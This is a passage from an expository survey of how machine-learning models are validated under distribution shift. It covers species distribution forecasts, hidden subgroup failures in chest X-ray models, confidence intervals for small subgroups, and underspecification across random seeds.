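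Cross-validation often decides how complex a model will be, so the choice of folds affects the forecast as well as the score. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-validation matters in species distribution models*, tuned MaxEnt for goatfishes, a family of coastal fish, once with random folds and once with spatial blocks. The two methods led to different settings for 57 of the 60 species whose models passed a quality check. The average Boyce index, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether records concentrate where predicted suitability is high, was 0.841 with random folds and 0.752 with blocks. Blocks are a harder test, so the lower score doesn't mean they produced worse models. The models tuned with blocks predicted about 9% more suitable sea area today than those tuned with random folds. Huang and colleagues had no independent records, so they could not tell which models transfer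 better.

*Paleorecords Reveal Biological Mechanisms Crucial for Reliable Species Range Shift Projections* (Van der Meersch, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models of European trees against fossil pollen from the last 12,000 years. Five were correlative models like those described so far. The other four were versions of two process-explicit models, which simulate processes such as frost damage, leafing dates and photosynthesis. All nine lost accuracy as the climate became less like today's, but the correlative models lost it fastest. They did significantly worse than the process-explicit models for the period before 8,200 years ago and about equally well for later periods.

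The two process-explicit models have about 30 and 80 parameters, but they kept their advantage in the early period even when fitted to present-day tree records in much the same way as the correlative models. Biological equations limit how a model can behave in an unfamiliar climate, and this seems to matter more than having few parameters. But such models require years of measurements, which exist for few species.

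### What past tests can support about 2070

Nobody can check a species distribution map for 2070 today. A resurvey is the closest test, but it covers only a small change in climate. In Britain, each climate variable in the later period correlated above 0.85 with its earlier values. Good results there would support forecasts for a few decades of similar change, but the models didn't predict well for the squares that changed.

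Van der Meersch and colleagues compared models with the pollen record. Early in the period they studied, the climate differed from the twentieth century's by about as much as they expect by 2060 under a middle emissions scenario. But the advantage of process-explicit models depends heavily on where each model placed the trees about 12,000 years ago, and the team could not check those starting maps against pollen. The climate was also moving towards today's conditions, not away from them as it is now. The team states that agreement with the past does not prove that projections will be valid.

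Failure in a past test is stronger evidence than success. If a model could not predict which squares a butterfly lost by the 1990s, there is little reason to trust its predictions for 2070. Passing shows that the model worked for particular species and a particular amount of climate change, which justifies more trust for similar species and changes than for others.

Agreement between models is even weaker evidence. Elith and colleagues note that all models can be wrong in the same way, for instance when a species hasn't reached all the places it could live. Huang and colleagues' two sets of goatfish models agree that the waters around Indonesia and the Philippines will probably lose species, but both use the same records and algorithm.

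Forecasters can start checking their projections early. *Machine learning applied to global scale species distribution models* projects ranges from 2015 to 2100 and compares those for 2015 to 2023 with new observations. This tests only the years closest to the present climate, but later records can extend the test. Such checks are not yet routine. *Modeling the effects of climate risk on primates globally* covers 424 species but evaluates its models on random 25% samples of the original records, which cannot show whether the models will hold in a different climate.

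## Can a good average score hide failure in a subgroup of patients?

A model can do well on average at a new site and still fail many of the patients there. The overall score counts every test case equally, so a large group of easy cases can outweigh a small group that the model handles badly. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) calls this hidden stratification when the small group is unlabelled.

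Their main example is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. The team tested a neural network trained on the NIH's public chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed were in patients without a drain, and then marked each pneumothorax in the test set as drained or undrained.

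| Pneumothorax cases | AUROC | Share detected at 50% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 94% |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 99% |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 85% |

The network did best on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated, who are at almost no further risk from the pneumothorax. Even when it raised false alarms on half of all X-rays without pneumothorax, it missed 15% of untreated cases, which can be life-threatening.

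The overall score depends on how many treated patients are in the test set. If both groups of cases are compared with the same non-cases, the overall AUROC is the average of the two group scores, weighted by the share *w* of cases that have a drain:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{all}}=w\times 0.94+(1-w)\times 0.77$$

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues put *w*, the share of pneumothorax cases with a drain, at 80%, which would give an overall score of 0.91. The 0.87 they report fits a share of about 60% better. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) lists drains in 1,692 of the 2,665 pneumothorax images in the dataset's official test set, or 63%, though Oakden-Rayner and colleagues may have used different images. At a hospital where only 20% of cases had a drain, the same network would score 0.80. *Clinically focused multi-cohort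 benchmarking as a tool for external validation* describes this pattern in another collection of X-rays, where CheXNet, a well-known network of the same kind, did poorly on pneumothorax without drains and improved as the share of drained cases rose.

Small untreated pneumothoraces are subtle enough that radiologists often miss them, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out, so they would be harder to detect even for a network that ignored drains. The gap therefore doesn't prove that the network relied on drains.

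Newer models show a similar gap. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models trained to match X-rays with radiologists' reports. Five detected pneumothorax better in images with drains than in images without them, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, was no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax on another dataset.

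Pedersen and colleagues fitted a new final layer to one of the six models, MedCLIP, and found a much smaller gap, with AUROCs of 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without. But they seem to have compared drained cases with drained non-cases, which a model can't tell apart by the drain. A model that relied entirely on drains would score 0.5 in both groups, so the small gap is weak evidence that MedCLIP ignores them. Software also produced the drain labels for the non-cases, and it had missed a drain in three of the five images the team inspected.

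### Why some groups do worse

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also studied the causes of subgroup failure on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs sorted into 20 broad classes, each with five narrower ones. They trained a network on the broad labels only and measured its accuracy within each narrow class. Accuracy on the worst narrow class could be more than 30 percentage points below accuracy on its broad class. When they shuffled the narrow labels at random, the variance in accuracy between narrow classes fell by 66% on average, so chance explains only about a third of the original variance.

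They then damaged the training data for single classes. Removing three quarters of the dolphin pictures lowered accuracy on dolphins from 78% to 64%, but accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%. Mislabeling a quarter of the mountain pictures lowered accuracy on mountains from 90% to 73%, and on their broad class from 87% to 82%. Accuracy on the broad classes alone would have shown only a modest decline.

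One network for detecting hip fractures had an AUROC of 0.994 and detected 98.1% of 643 fractures. But it detected only 90.0% of the 38 subtle fractures and 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone.

Models don't always do worse on rare groups, though. In a set of limb X-rays labelled normal or abnormal, a network reached an AUROC of 0.98 on images with metal implants, which made up 11%, and 0.76 on degenerative joint disease, which made up 43%. Metal is easy to see, while joint disease is subtle and the original labels had marked only 60% of cases as abnormal, probably because radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that this gap matters to patients, since joint disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding.

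### Three ways of finding the groups

Researchers can list the important groups in advance and label them in the test set. A professional body could agree on such a list, and *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* calls for test sets to include the information needed to identify each group. The list will miss any group its writers didn't think of, and a new treatment can make it out of date. Labelling every combination of disease, age and equipment is also impractical.

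A performance gap between the groups an audit compares can also come from a factor the audit doesn't check. In two public X-ray datasets, chest drains are more common in one sex than in the other, and *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) proposes that this contributes to the difference in pneumothorax detection between men and women. An audit by sex alone would show the difference but not the possible role of drains.

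An expert can also review the model's mistakes, which is how the radiologist found the drain problem. The reviewer doesn't need a list of subgroups, but has to recognise what the mistakes have in common. Rare groups are easy to miss because they produce few errors, even if the model gets most of their cases wrong.

Software can also search for groups by clustering, which puts similar cases together. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the pneumothorax cases by the network's internal features, the numbers it computes just before its output. They divided the cases into two to five clusters and looked for large clusters with very different error rates. In the high-error cluster, 17% of the cases had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. The same method failed on the limb X-rays, where metal implants made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other. Clustering misses any group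 that the internal features don't separate, and some groups can't be told apart on an image at all. A person also still has to work out what the cases in a cluster share.

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested a newer clustering method that doesn't need the true diagnoses. They added two artificial marks to chest X-rays, and the method found groups with the right accuracies without any information about either mark. On unaltered X-rays, it found groups with accuracy below 60%, while most groups were around 90%. Splitting the same images by 20 recorded attributes, including sex and age, revealed no group with accuracy that low.

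Their most striking result, a group of 738 skin lesions with 5% accuracy, is less convincing. Only 17 of these lesions were malignant, so the model must have wrongly called at least 684 of the 721 benign ones malignant. The method groups images partly by the model's prediction, so lesions the model calls malignant tend to end up together. Where cancer is rare, most of those predictions are wrong, so such a group can have very low accuracy even if no particular type of lesion confuses the model.

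### Small groups and chance findings

Once auditors have found a group, they need enough cases to measure how the model does on it. Suppose a model detects 18 of the 20 sick patients in a group, a sensitivity of 90%. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives 77% to 103%, which is impossible at the upper end. Wilson's formula avoids this:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

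Here p̂ is the observed share, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the model detects 18 of 20 sick patients in a group, the interval runs from 70% to 97%, so it could be missing anywhere from 3% to 30% of the group's sick patients. The interval narrows slowly as n grows.

| Sick patients in the group | Detected | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% |
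| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% |

Only patients with the disease count towards sensitivity. If a group makes up 5% of a hospital's patients and 10% of that group has the disease, the hospital needs about 4,000 patients in its test set to get 20 cases from the group.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms, because some groups will look bad by chance. If a model works equally well for everyone and an auditor runs independent tests on 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The worst group's result is especially misleading. If 15 groups each have 20 sick patients and the true sensitivity is 90% in all of them, there is about an even chance that the observed sensitivity will be 75% or less in at least one group.

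The standard correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with 20 groups each test has to meet a threshold of 0.25%. This prevents most false findings but makes real failures in small groups even harder to detect. It is often better to search for groups in one part of the data and test the suspicious ones in another. Bissoto and colleagues did this by forming their groups on one set of images and measuring accuracy on a separate set. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), which studies how people use tools that search for such groups, notes that most earlier evaluations with human users never checked whether the groups people described really did worse.

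The hip-fracture result holds up reasonably well after allowing for the number of comparisons. The researchers compared nine types of fracture with the overall result and found two with p-values below 0.01. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, at least one such result would turn up about 9% of the time, and two or more well under 1% of the time. These figures are approximate because the fracture types overlap.

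### How often anyone checks commercial products

*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) covers 545 published studies that validated 252 commercial radiology products. Of the studies, 392 broke down their patients by sex, age group, or race or ethnicity. Only 77 of the 545 (14%) gave both the size of the groups and the product's performance in them, and only 8 did so for race or ethnicity. Neither newer studies nor manufacturer-funded studies were significantly more likely to report results by group.

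When a study publishes only an overall figure, the figure for a group can be almost anything. If the overall sensitivity is S and a group supplies a share *x* of the sick patients, the worst case is that every missed patient belongs to that group:

$$S_{\min}=1-\frac{1-S}{x}$$

A widely studied chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84%, and 47% of the patients were women. If women also made up 47% of the sick patients, the sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. For a group that made up 14% of the sick patients, it could be zero. The average alone can't rule out that all the errors fall on one group, though this is unlikely.

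Even the studies that could be broken down by group are often too small. Walston and colleagues looked at 21 datasets used to test tuberculosis software and judged that 14 (67%) were at risk of having too few patients for an analysis by sex. They wanted to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within about 5 percentage points, which takes 139 people with tuberculosis of each sex. Where 10% of patients have the disease, that means about 2,800 patients in total, and one such study had 1,232. Comparing the sexes takes even more patients. By the usual calculation, a study would need nearly 700 cases of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting that a product finds 90% of cases in men and 85% in women.

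One researcher designed the review and carried out the search, so it may have missed studies, and it can't cover products newer than November 2024, when the search ended. It also counted only demographic groups. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) evaluated a commercial product separately on patients with chest drains and with various fractures. The 2020 findings are a reason to do this kind of audit, but the review wouldn't count one without results by age, sex or race.

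Only half of American hospitals that use predictive models check them for bias, and two thirds check their accuracy, according to a figure cited in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026). An audit also covers only the version tested, because retraining a model from a different random start can change its accuracy on one skin type while the average stays the same.

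### Equal performance or a better worst case

Researchers disagree about what to aim for once they have found a gap. Write R_g(f) for the average loss of model f in group g. One aim is to make the losses equal, or nearly so. Another is to make the largest of them as small as possible:

$$\min_f\;\max_g\;R_g(f)$$

GroupDRO, the standard method for the second aim, gives extra weight during training to whichever group is currently doing worst.

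The main objection to requiring equal performance across groups is that developers can achieve it by making the model worse. If a model detects 95% of cases in one group and 80% in another, lowering the first figure to 80% closes the gap but helps nobody. Raising the lower figure to 86% while the higher one falls to 93% leaves a gap, but the model finds more cases than before if both groups have the same number of cases. The case for equality is stronger when patients compete for scarce resources such as intensive-care beds, because better detection in one group can then push patients in the other group down the queue.

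Some performance gaps between groups also come from the disease. In *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities*, the software had an AUROC of 0.90 for people without HIV and 0.83 for people with it. Radiologists also did worse on patients with HIV, detecting 66% of cases, compared with 83% in patients without it. Requiring equal performance could mean missing more tuberculosis in people without HIV. The software met the World Health Organization's targets for patients without HIV, with 90% sensitivity and 72% specificity, but missed them for patients with HIV, with 82% and 65%. A minimum standard for every group therefore seems more useful than equal performance in this case.

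Trying to improve a weak group's results by training on extra copies of its cases can lower performance in other groups, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues knew of no method in 2020 that reliably avoided this. Methods that target the worst group also require knowing which group each patient is in. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes newer methods that need fewer labels, some of which give more weight to cases on which the model does poorly, but says that they still assume someone can identify the groups that matter.

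The missing labels also limit research on remedies. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) tests a remedy for the drain shortcut on CheXpert, another large collection of X-rays, which has no drain labels. The researchers trained a classifier to label drains, checked it on 60 images (AUROC 0.84), and kept only the X-rays with the most extreme scores. These images probably show drains more clearly than ordinary X-rays, so the results may not carry over to ordinary X-rays.

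A model that performs equally well across patient groups at one hospital may not do so at another. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) compares many chest X-ray models on MIMIC-CXR, the dataset used to develop them, and on outside datasets. Models with a higher overall AUROC on MIMIC-CXR also tended to have a higher AUROC on the outside datasets, but the gaps between patient groups were not as consistent across datasets. For fluid around the lungs, models with smaller gaps between age groups on MIMIC-CXR almost always had smaller gaps on the outside datasets (correlation 0.98), but for other combinations of disease and patient group the link was weak or absent. The models with the best trade-off between accuracy and equality on MIMIC-CXR were often not the best on the outside datasets. A hospital can therefore use outside results to shortlist models by overall accuracy,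 but it has to measure the gaps on its own patients, and it may take years to collect enough cases from its smallest groups.

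## Why do equally accurate models behave differently under stress tests?

Training the same neural network twice on the same data can produce models with almost the same average score but different accuracy in a subgroup. This happens because training involves random choices, such as the starting values of the weights and the order of the examples. A number called the random seed determines these choices, and developers normally have no reason to prefer one seed to another.

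D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the development source. As before, R_P(f) is a model's average loss on that source. If ℱ is the set of all models the procedure could return, the ones it cannot tell apart are

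$$\mathcal F^{*}=\Bigl\{f\in\mathcal F:\;R_P(f)\le \min_{g\in\mathcal F}R_P(g)+\varepsilon\Bigr\}$$

where ε is a difference too small to matter. These models can have very different average losses at a new site, and nothing in the development data favours the ones that do well there. The seed, or some other arbitrary choice, then decides which of them a hospital gets.

### When every copy fails and when only some do

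Some shortcuts raise the ordinary test score. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have had information that the photograph doesn't show, so a model that uses the ink scores higher than one that ignores it. Every training run optimised for the best score will therefore produce a model that uses the ink and does worse on unmarked skin. The networks that recognised a hospital from its X-rays also scored higher by using a shortcut.

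In an underspecified problem, a model with a flaw scores just as well as one without it, and training produces one or the other depending on the random seed.

Retraining a model several times with different random seeds helps find the cause of a failure. If all the copies do about equally badly on a stress test, the cause is probably the data, the type of model or the difficulty of the task, and trying more seeds won't help. If their results differ widely, the same procedure could have produced a model that did better on the stress test and was just as accurate on ordinary tests. Both causes can be present at once, as when the data contain a shortcut and the seed affects how heavily each copy relies on it.

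### Two epidemics with the same beginning

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate underspecification with a standard epidemic model that has only two unknown numbers. In a population of N people, S can still catch the disease and I are infected. The number of infected people changes at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I-\frac{I}{D}$$

Here β is the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone could still catch the disease, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, S/N is close to 1, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts determine this difference but not β and D separately.

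| | β = 0.4, D = 5 days | β = 0.3, D = 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth per day | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| People infected by each early case (βD) | 2 | 3 |
| Share of the population infected at the peak | 15% | 30% |

In both epidemics, cases double every three and a half days at first. The number of infected people peaks when S/N has fallen to 1/(βD), which is a half in the first epidemic and a third in the second. Writing r for βD, and assuming that the epidemic starts from a few cases, the share of the population infected at the peak is

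$$1-\frac{1+\ln r}{r}$$

In D'Amour and colleagues' epidemic simulation, the starting guess for D, the average time a person stays infectious, determined which fit the program returned. Two fits that matched the observed cases equally well predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. A forecaster who tested both on held-out days from the first weeks would find them equally good. The simulated cases came from the epidemic model itself, so the failure wasn't caused by using the wrong type of model.

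Information from outside the case counts solves the problem. If doctors establish that patients stay infectious for about five days, the transmission rate β has to be 0.4 to match the early growth, and the predicted peak is 15%. Epidemiologists who advise governments similarly use measurements of viral levels in patients and data on how often people meet.

### Stress tests and how to run them

A stress test checks one required behaviour that the ordinary test set doesn't check. D'Amour and colleagues use three types:

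- A stratified test divides the ordinary test set by some feature, such as skin type, and computes the score in each part. Subgroup audits are stratified tests.
- A shifted test computes the average score on data that differ from the development data in a specified way. Developers can collect such data, for example with a new camera, or make them by blurring the original images.
- A contrastive test changes something about an individual case and compares the model's outputs before and after. DeGrave and colleagues did this when they swapped the side markers on two X-rays.

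A contrastive test can reveal a problem that doesn't show up in an average score. If moving blood tests to another time of day raises the predicted risk for half the patients and lowers it for the rest, the average score may hardly change, even though many decisions have.

To find out whether a procedure is underspecified, a team runs the stress tests on several copies of the model.

1. Train the model several times, changing only the seed or another choice that shouldn't matter.
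2. Score every copy on the ordinary test set, and confirm that the scores are nearly equal.
3. Run the stress tests on every copy.
4. Compare the spread of the stress-test scores with the spread of the ordinary scores, or with the gap between different types of model.
5. Compute the rank correlation between ordinary and stress-test scores, which is 1 if both put the copies in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. If it is high, the copies weren't really equal, and the ordinary test could have identified the better ones.
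6. Check that the copies differ systematically. Scores on a small test set vary a lot by chance, so a wide spread is not enough by itself.

### What changing the seed did

D'Amour and colleagues applied this procedure to two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, from scratch. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that its developers had pretrained on a much bigger collection, and varied only the final stage of training. The stress tests used artificially damaged ImageNet test images and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

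| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the 50 ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If their scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst copies would typically differ by about 11 percentage points on pixelated images and by half a point on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was at best a weak guide to its accuracy on damaged ones. Pretraining on more data made BiT far more accurate than ResNet-50 on every stress test, but its accuracy still depended on the seed, and on images with changed contrast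 it varied more with the seed than ResNet-50's did.

The seed also mattered in two medical imaging systems. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, using different random seeds, and tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The AUROC varied more between copies on the new camera than on the ordinary test set, and the smaller number of new images (287, against 3,712) could not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the fifth. A clinic that bought such a camera could therefore get different risk estimates depending on the seed.

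The evidence from a network that classifies skin conditions is weaker. The accuracy of its ten copies varied more within some skin types than overall, so some copies would look less fair than others in an audit. To see how much of this was chance, the researchers shuffled the skin-type labels among the test images and measured the variation again. Of the four skin types they report, only type IV (798 images) stood out, with a p-value of 0.03. The other three p-values ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. If the four tests were independent and the seed had no effect, at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower would turn up about 11% of the time.

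Ten copies also give only a rough measure of the spread. If scores follow a bell curve and the standard deviation across ten copies is 2 points, a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 1.4 to 3.7 points.

D'Amour and colleagues used a model that predicts acute kidney injury from the hospital records of 703,782 American veterans. Staff usually take routine blood samples in the morning and extra ones from patients they are worried about, so the timing of a test is a clue to a patient's condition, but routines may differ at other hospitals. The team shifted all records by a fixed number of hours and removed blood tests that aren't needed to diagnose kidney injury. The scores of the 15 versions of the model fell and varied more. In two versions that differed only in their random seeds, the changes reversed some decisions, mostly for different patients.

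Even a linear model can be underspecified. A polygenic risk score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait, here the pressure inside the eye. Variants often occur together in clusters, and analysts can't tell from the data which variant in a cluster affects the eye, so they pick one from each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores by picking different variants and found them about equally accurate for British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Accuracy varied far more for non-British participants, and a score's accuracy in one group was only weakly related to its accuracy in the other (rank correlation 0.135, 95% interval 0.07 to 0.20). One standard way of choosing the variants gave slightly more accurate scores for British participants but not for non-British participants.

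The team also trained BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, five times from scratch, then adapted each version 20 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 resulting models got between 83.4% and 84.4% of the ordinary test cases right. In one stress test, the paired sentences share many words but neither follows from the other, so a model that counts shared words fails. The rank correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on this test was 0.07, compared with about 0.4 for a test on sentences with spelling errors. Scores on different stress tests were mostly unrelated to each other, so a model that passes one may well fail another.

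Both pretraining and fine-tuning contributed to the variation in BERT's stress-test results. Few teams that adapt a large pretrained model can afford to repeat the pretraining. If they vary only the fine-tuning seed, as D'Amour and colleagues did with BiT, they will probably underestimate how much the results depend on chance. These experiments are from 2020, and the amount of variation may be different in today's much larger models.

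### Accuracy before and after a shift often rises together

Although ordinary accuracy was a poor guide for the 1,000 genetic scores, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that it is often an excellent one. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary test data against its accuracy on shifted data. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a line.

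R² was 0.984 for 162 satellite-image classifiers trained on images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018. The models were less accurate on the later images, but almost all kept their rank. For models that identify animals in camera-trap photographs, tested on cameras at new locations, R² was 0.881 with ImageNet pretraining and 0.536 without it.

The points form a straight line only after a change of scale. Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97.5% becomes 1.96. On this scale,

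$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy after the shift})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ordinary accuracy})+b$$

With *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0, for example, an ordinary accuracy of 90% becomes 81.5% after the shift, and 95% becomes 87.5%.

Miller and colleagues offer a theory of why such lines occur. In their theory, two classes are round clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions, and a linear model separates them. The shift stretches the clouds, changes the distance between them and pushes them in a random direction. With so many dimensions, that direction is almost at right angles to whichever direction a given model uses, so the push affects all models about equally and their accuracies fall along one line.

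The theory fails if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. Random noise added to every pixel does this, because real images vary much more in some directions than in others. On images with such noise, R² was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise varied in the same pattern as the images.

### Tissue slides from a new hospital

The linear relationship between accuracy at the training hospitals and accuracy at a new hospital disappeared on Camelyon17, a set of lymph-node images from breast cancer patients in which models have to recognise tumour tissue. The images come from several hospitals, which stain and scan their slides differently. Among models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The variation remained after Miller and colleagues averaged each type of model over ten training runs, so the random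 seed was not the only cause. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't help. Training on strongly altered copies of the images reduced the variation but didn't remove it.

Models that are more accurate on familiar data can even be less accurate elsewhere. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, took ten networks for Camelyon17 that differed only in their random seeds and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions that did best on the familiar hospitals did worse at the new one. The pattern was faint because accuracy on the familiar hospitals varied so little, but it became obvious after they added models deliberately trained to rely on different features.

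The researchers then showed how easy this is to miss. When they plotted all ten networks together and kept only the versions with ten passes, the points formed a vertical band, with almost equal ordinary accuracy but very different accuracy at the new hospital. Anyone who discards every model with less than the best ordinary accuracy can see only such a band.

Inverse patterns also appeared in four of five other datasets, to different degrees, but these results don't show how common the problem is. The likely cause is that models learn a shortcut that works on the training data. In a simple linear example, adding a misleading feature lowers the error at the original site and raises it at the new one.

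Label errors can also reverse the relation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) tested models on satellite images from the same source as Miller and colleagues', altered so that location gave a clue to the label. With clean labels, accuracy before and after the shift rose together. When the team added wrong labels and trained the models until they memorised these errors, models with higher accuracy before the shift tended to have lower accuracy after it. Stopping training early preserved the usual relation. This may matter for hospital datasets whose labels come from software that reads doctors' reports, because such labels contain errors.

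### How both findings can be true

Miller and colleagues compared weak models with strong ones, a range of accuracy wide enough for a line to stand out clearly. D'Amour and colleagues compared copies of the same model whose ordinary accuracy was almost identical. With *a* = 0.7, a spread of 0.1 points around 76% would still be about 0.1 points after the shift, and even a little scatter around the line would hide it. When D'Amour and colleagues compared different models, their results resembled Miller and colleagues'. BiT beat ResNet-50 by 10 points on ordinary images and by 12 to 42 points on the five stress tests. Ordinary accuracy can thus be a good way to choose between two very different models even when it is useless for choosing between two copies of one.

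The kind of shift also matters. Miller and colleagues' theory requires a shift that is unrelated to the particular models. D'Amour and colleagues analysed the opposite case, a small shift chosen to harm one specific model. That model's error tripled, while a model of the same type with equal ordinary accuracy but different random weights was barely affected. A new scanner may also affect some copies of a model more than others, though by accident, if its images differ from the old ones in the features that some copies rely on and others ignore. That would produce the variation in the retinal and tissue models.

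Teney and colleagues order the patterns relating ordinary to shifted accuracy by the size of the shift. Under a mild shift, the two rise together. A larger shift makes more features misleading, so models with equal ordinary accuracy may differ widely in shifted accuracy, or higher ordinary accuracy may go with lower shifted accuracy. Under an extreme shift, no model does well. The ordering is informal, and they stress that nobody can know in advance where a new task falls. A hospital therefore can't infer from results on satellite images that the tumour detector with the highest ordinary accuracy will also be the most accurate on its own slides.

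### What a development team can do

The easiest precaution is to train several copies of a model with different random seeds and run the stress tests on all of them. A vendor has to test the exact version it will deliver and test again after retraining. Comparing two types of model requires several copies of each, because a single copy of the worse type may score higher by chance.

Models that differ only in their random seeds may be too similar to expose the problem. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, train several models at once and penalise them for responding to the same changes in an image. If many models can satisfy this penalty and still predict well, the data leave much about the model undetermined. Some of these models did better on shifted data than models trained in the ordinary way, but developers still need outside information, such as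 data from another site or an expert's judgement, to identify them.

A team with several good copies can choose the one that does best on the stress tests. Averaging all the copies' predictions is a popular alternative, but D'Amour and colleagues warn that it isn't guaranteed to beat a careful choice, because some copies generalise poorly. After choosing, the team needs separate data for the final check. For example, it could choose among ten retinal models using images from one new camera and report the accuracy on images from a second.

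As with choosing among candidates at a held-out hospital, the winner's score on the first camera would be too high. Suppose the ten models' true accuracies on that camera have a standard deviation of 1 point around an average of 85%, and the team has 287 images from it. Random error then adds about 2 points to each score. If these errors are independent, the winner will seem about 3.6 points better than the average model but will really be only about 0.7 points better. (Models tested on the same images share some of their errors, so the real exaggeration would be smaller.)

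Results also depend on the choice of stress test. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared public tests of whether training methods prevent models from relying on misleading features. The best methods on one test did poorly on another. They advise choosing a method by its results on the test that most resembles the problem at hand. For a pneumothorax detector, that would be a test on X-rays of patients with and without chest drains.

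Developers can also build a requirement into the training. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, predicted ten-year survival after treatment for prostate cancer, using data from 85,432 American patients. Their model, a set of decision trees, had learned some implausible relationships. For example, raising the cancer stage while keeping everything else fixed sometimes increased predicted survival. They surveyed five clinicians and identified nine features, including age, tumour stage and other illnesses, for which a higher value should never raise predicted survival. They then trained a second model that had to follow this rule.

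Both models had an AUROC of 0.77. Across 18 smaller training sets of 100 to 8,000 patients, the rule visibly improved the AUROC only with 100 or 200 patients. As the training data grew, the gap between the two models' predictions for individual patients levelled off instead of disappearing. More patients from the same database would therefore probably not have taught the first model the clinicians' rule.

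D'Amour and colleagues had a similar result with their kidney model, which did equally well on ordinary test data when they trained it without the time of day. If a constraint like this leaves accuracy on ordinary test data unchanged, that suggests the problem was underspecification. If accuracy drops, the excluded feature was improving predictions at the original site, and the developers have to judge whether it will do so elsewhere.

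Vallon and colleagues tested both models on held-out patients from the same database as the training data. Their results show that the rule does no harm there, but finding out whether it makes predictions more accurate at a new hospital would require testing on patients from another source.

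## Can accuracy at a new site be estimated without labels?

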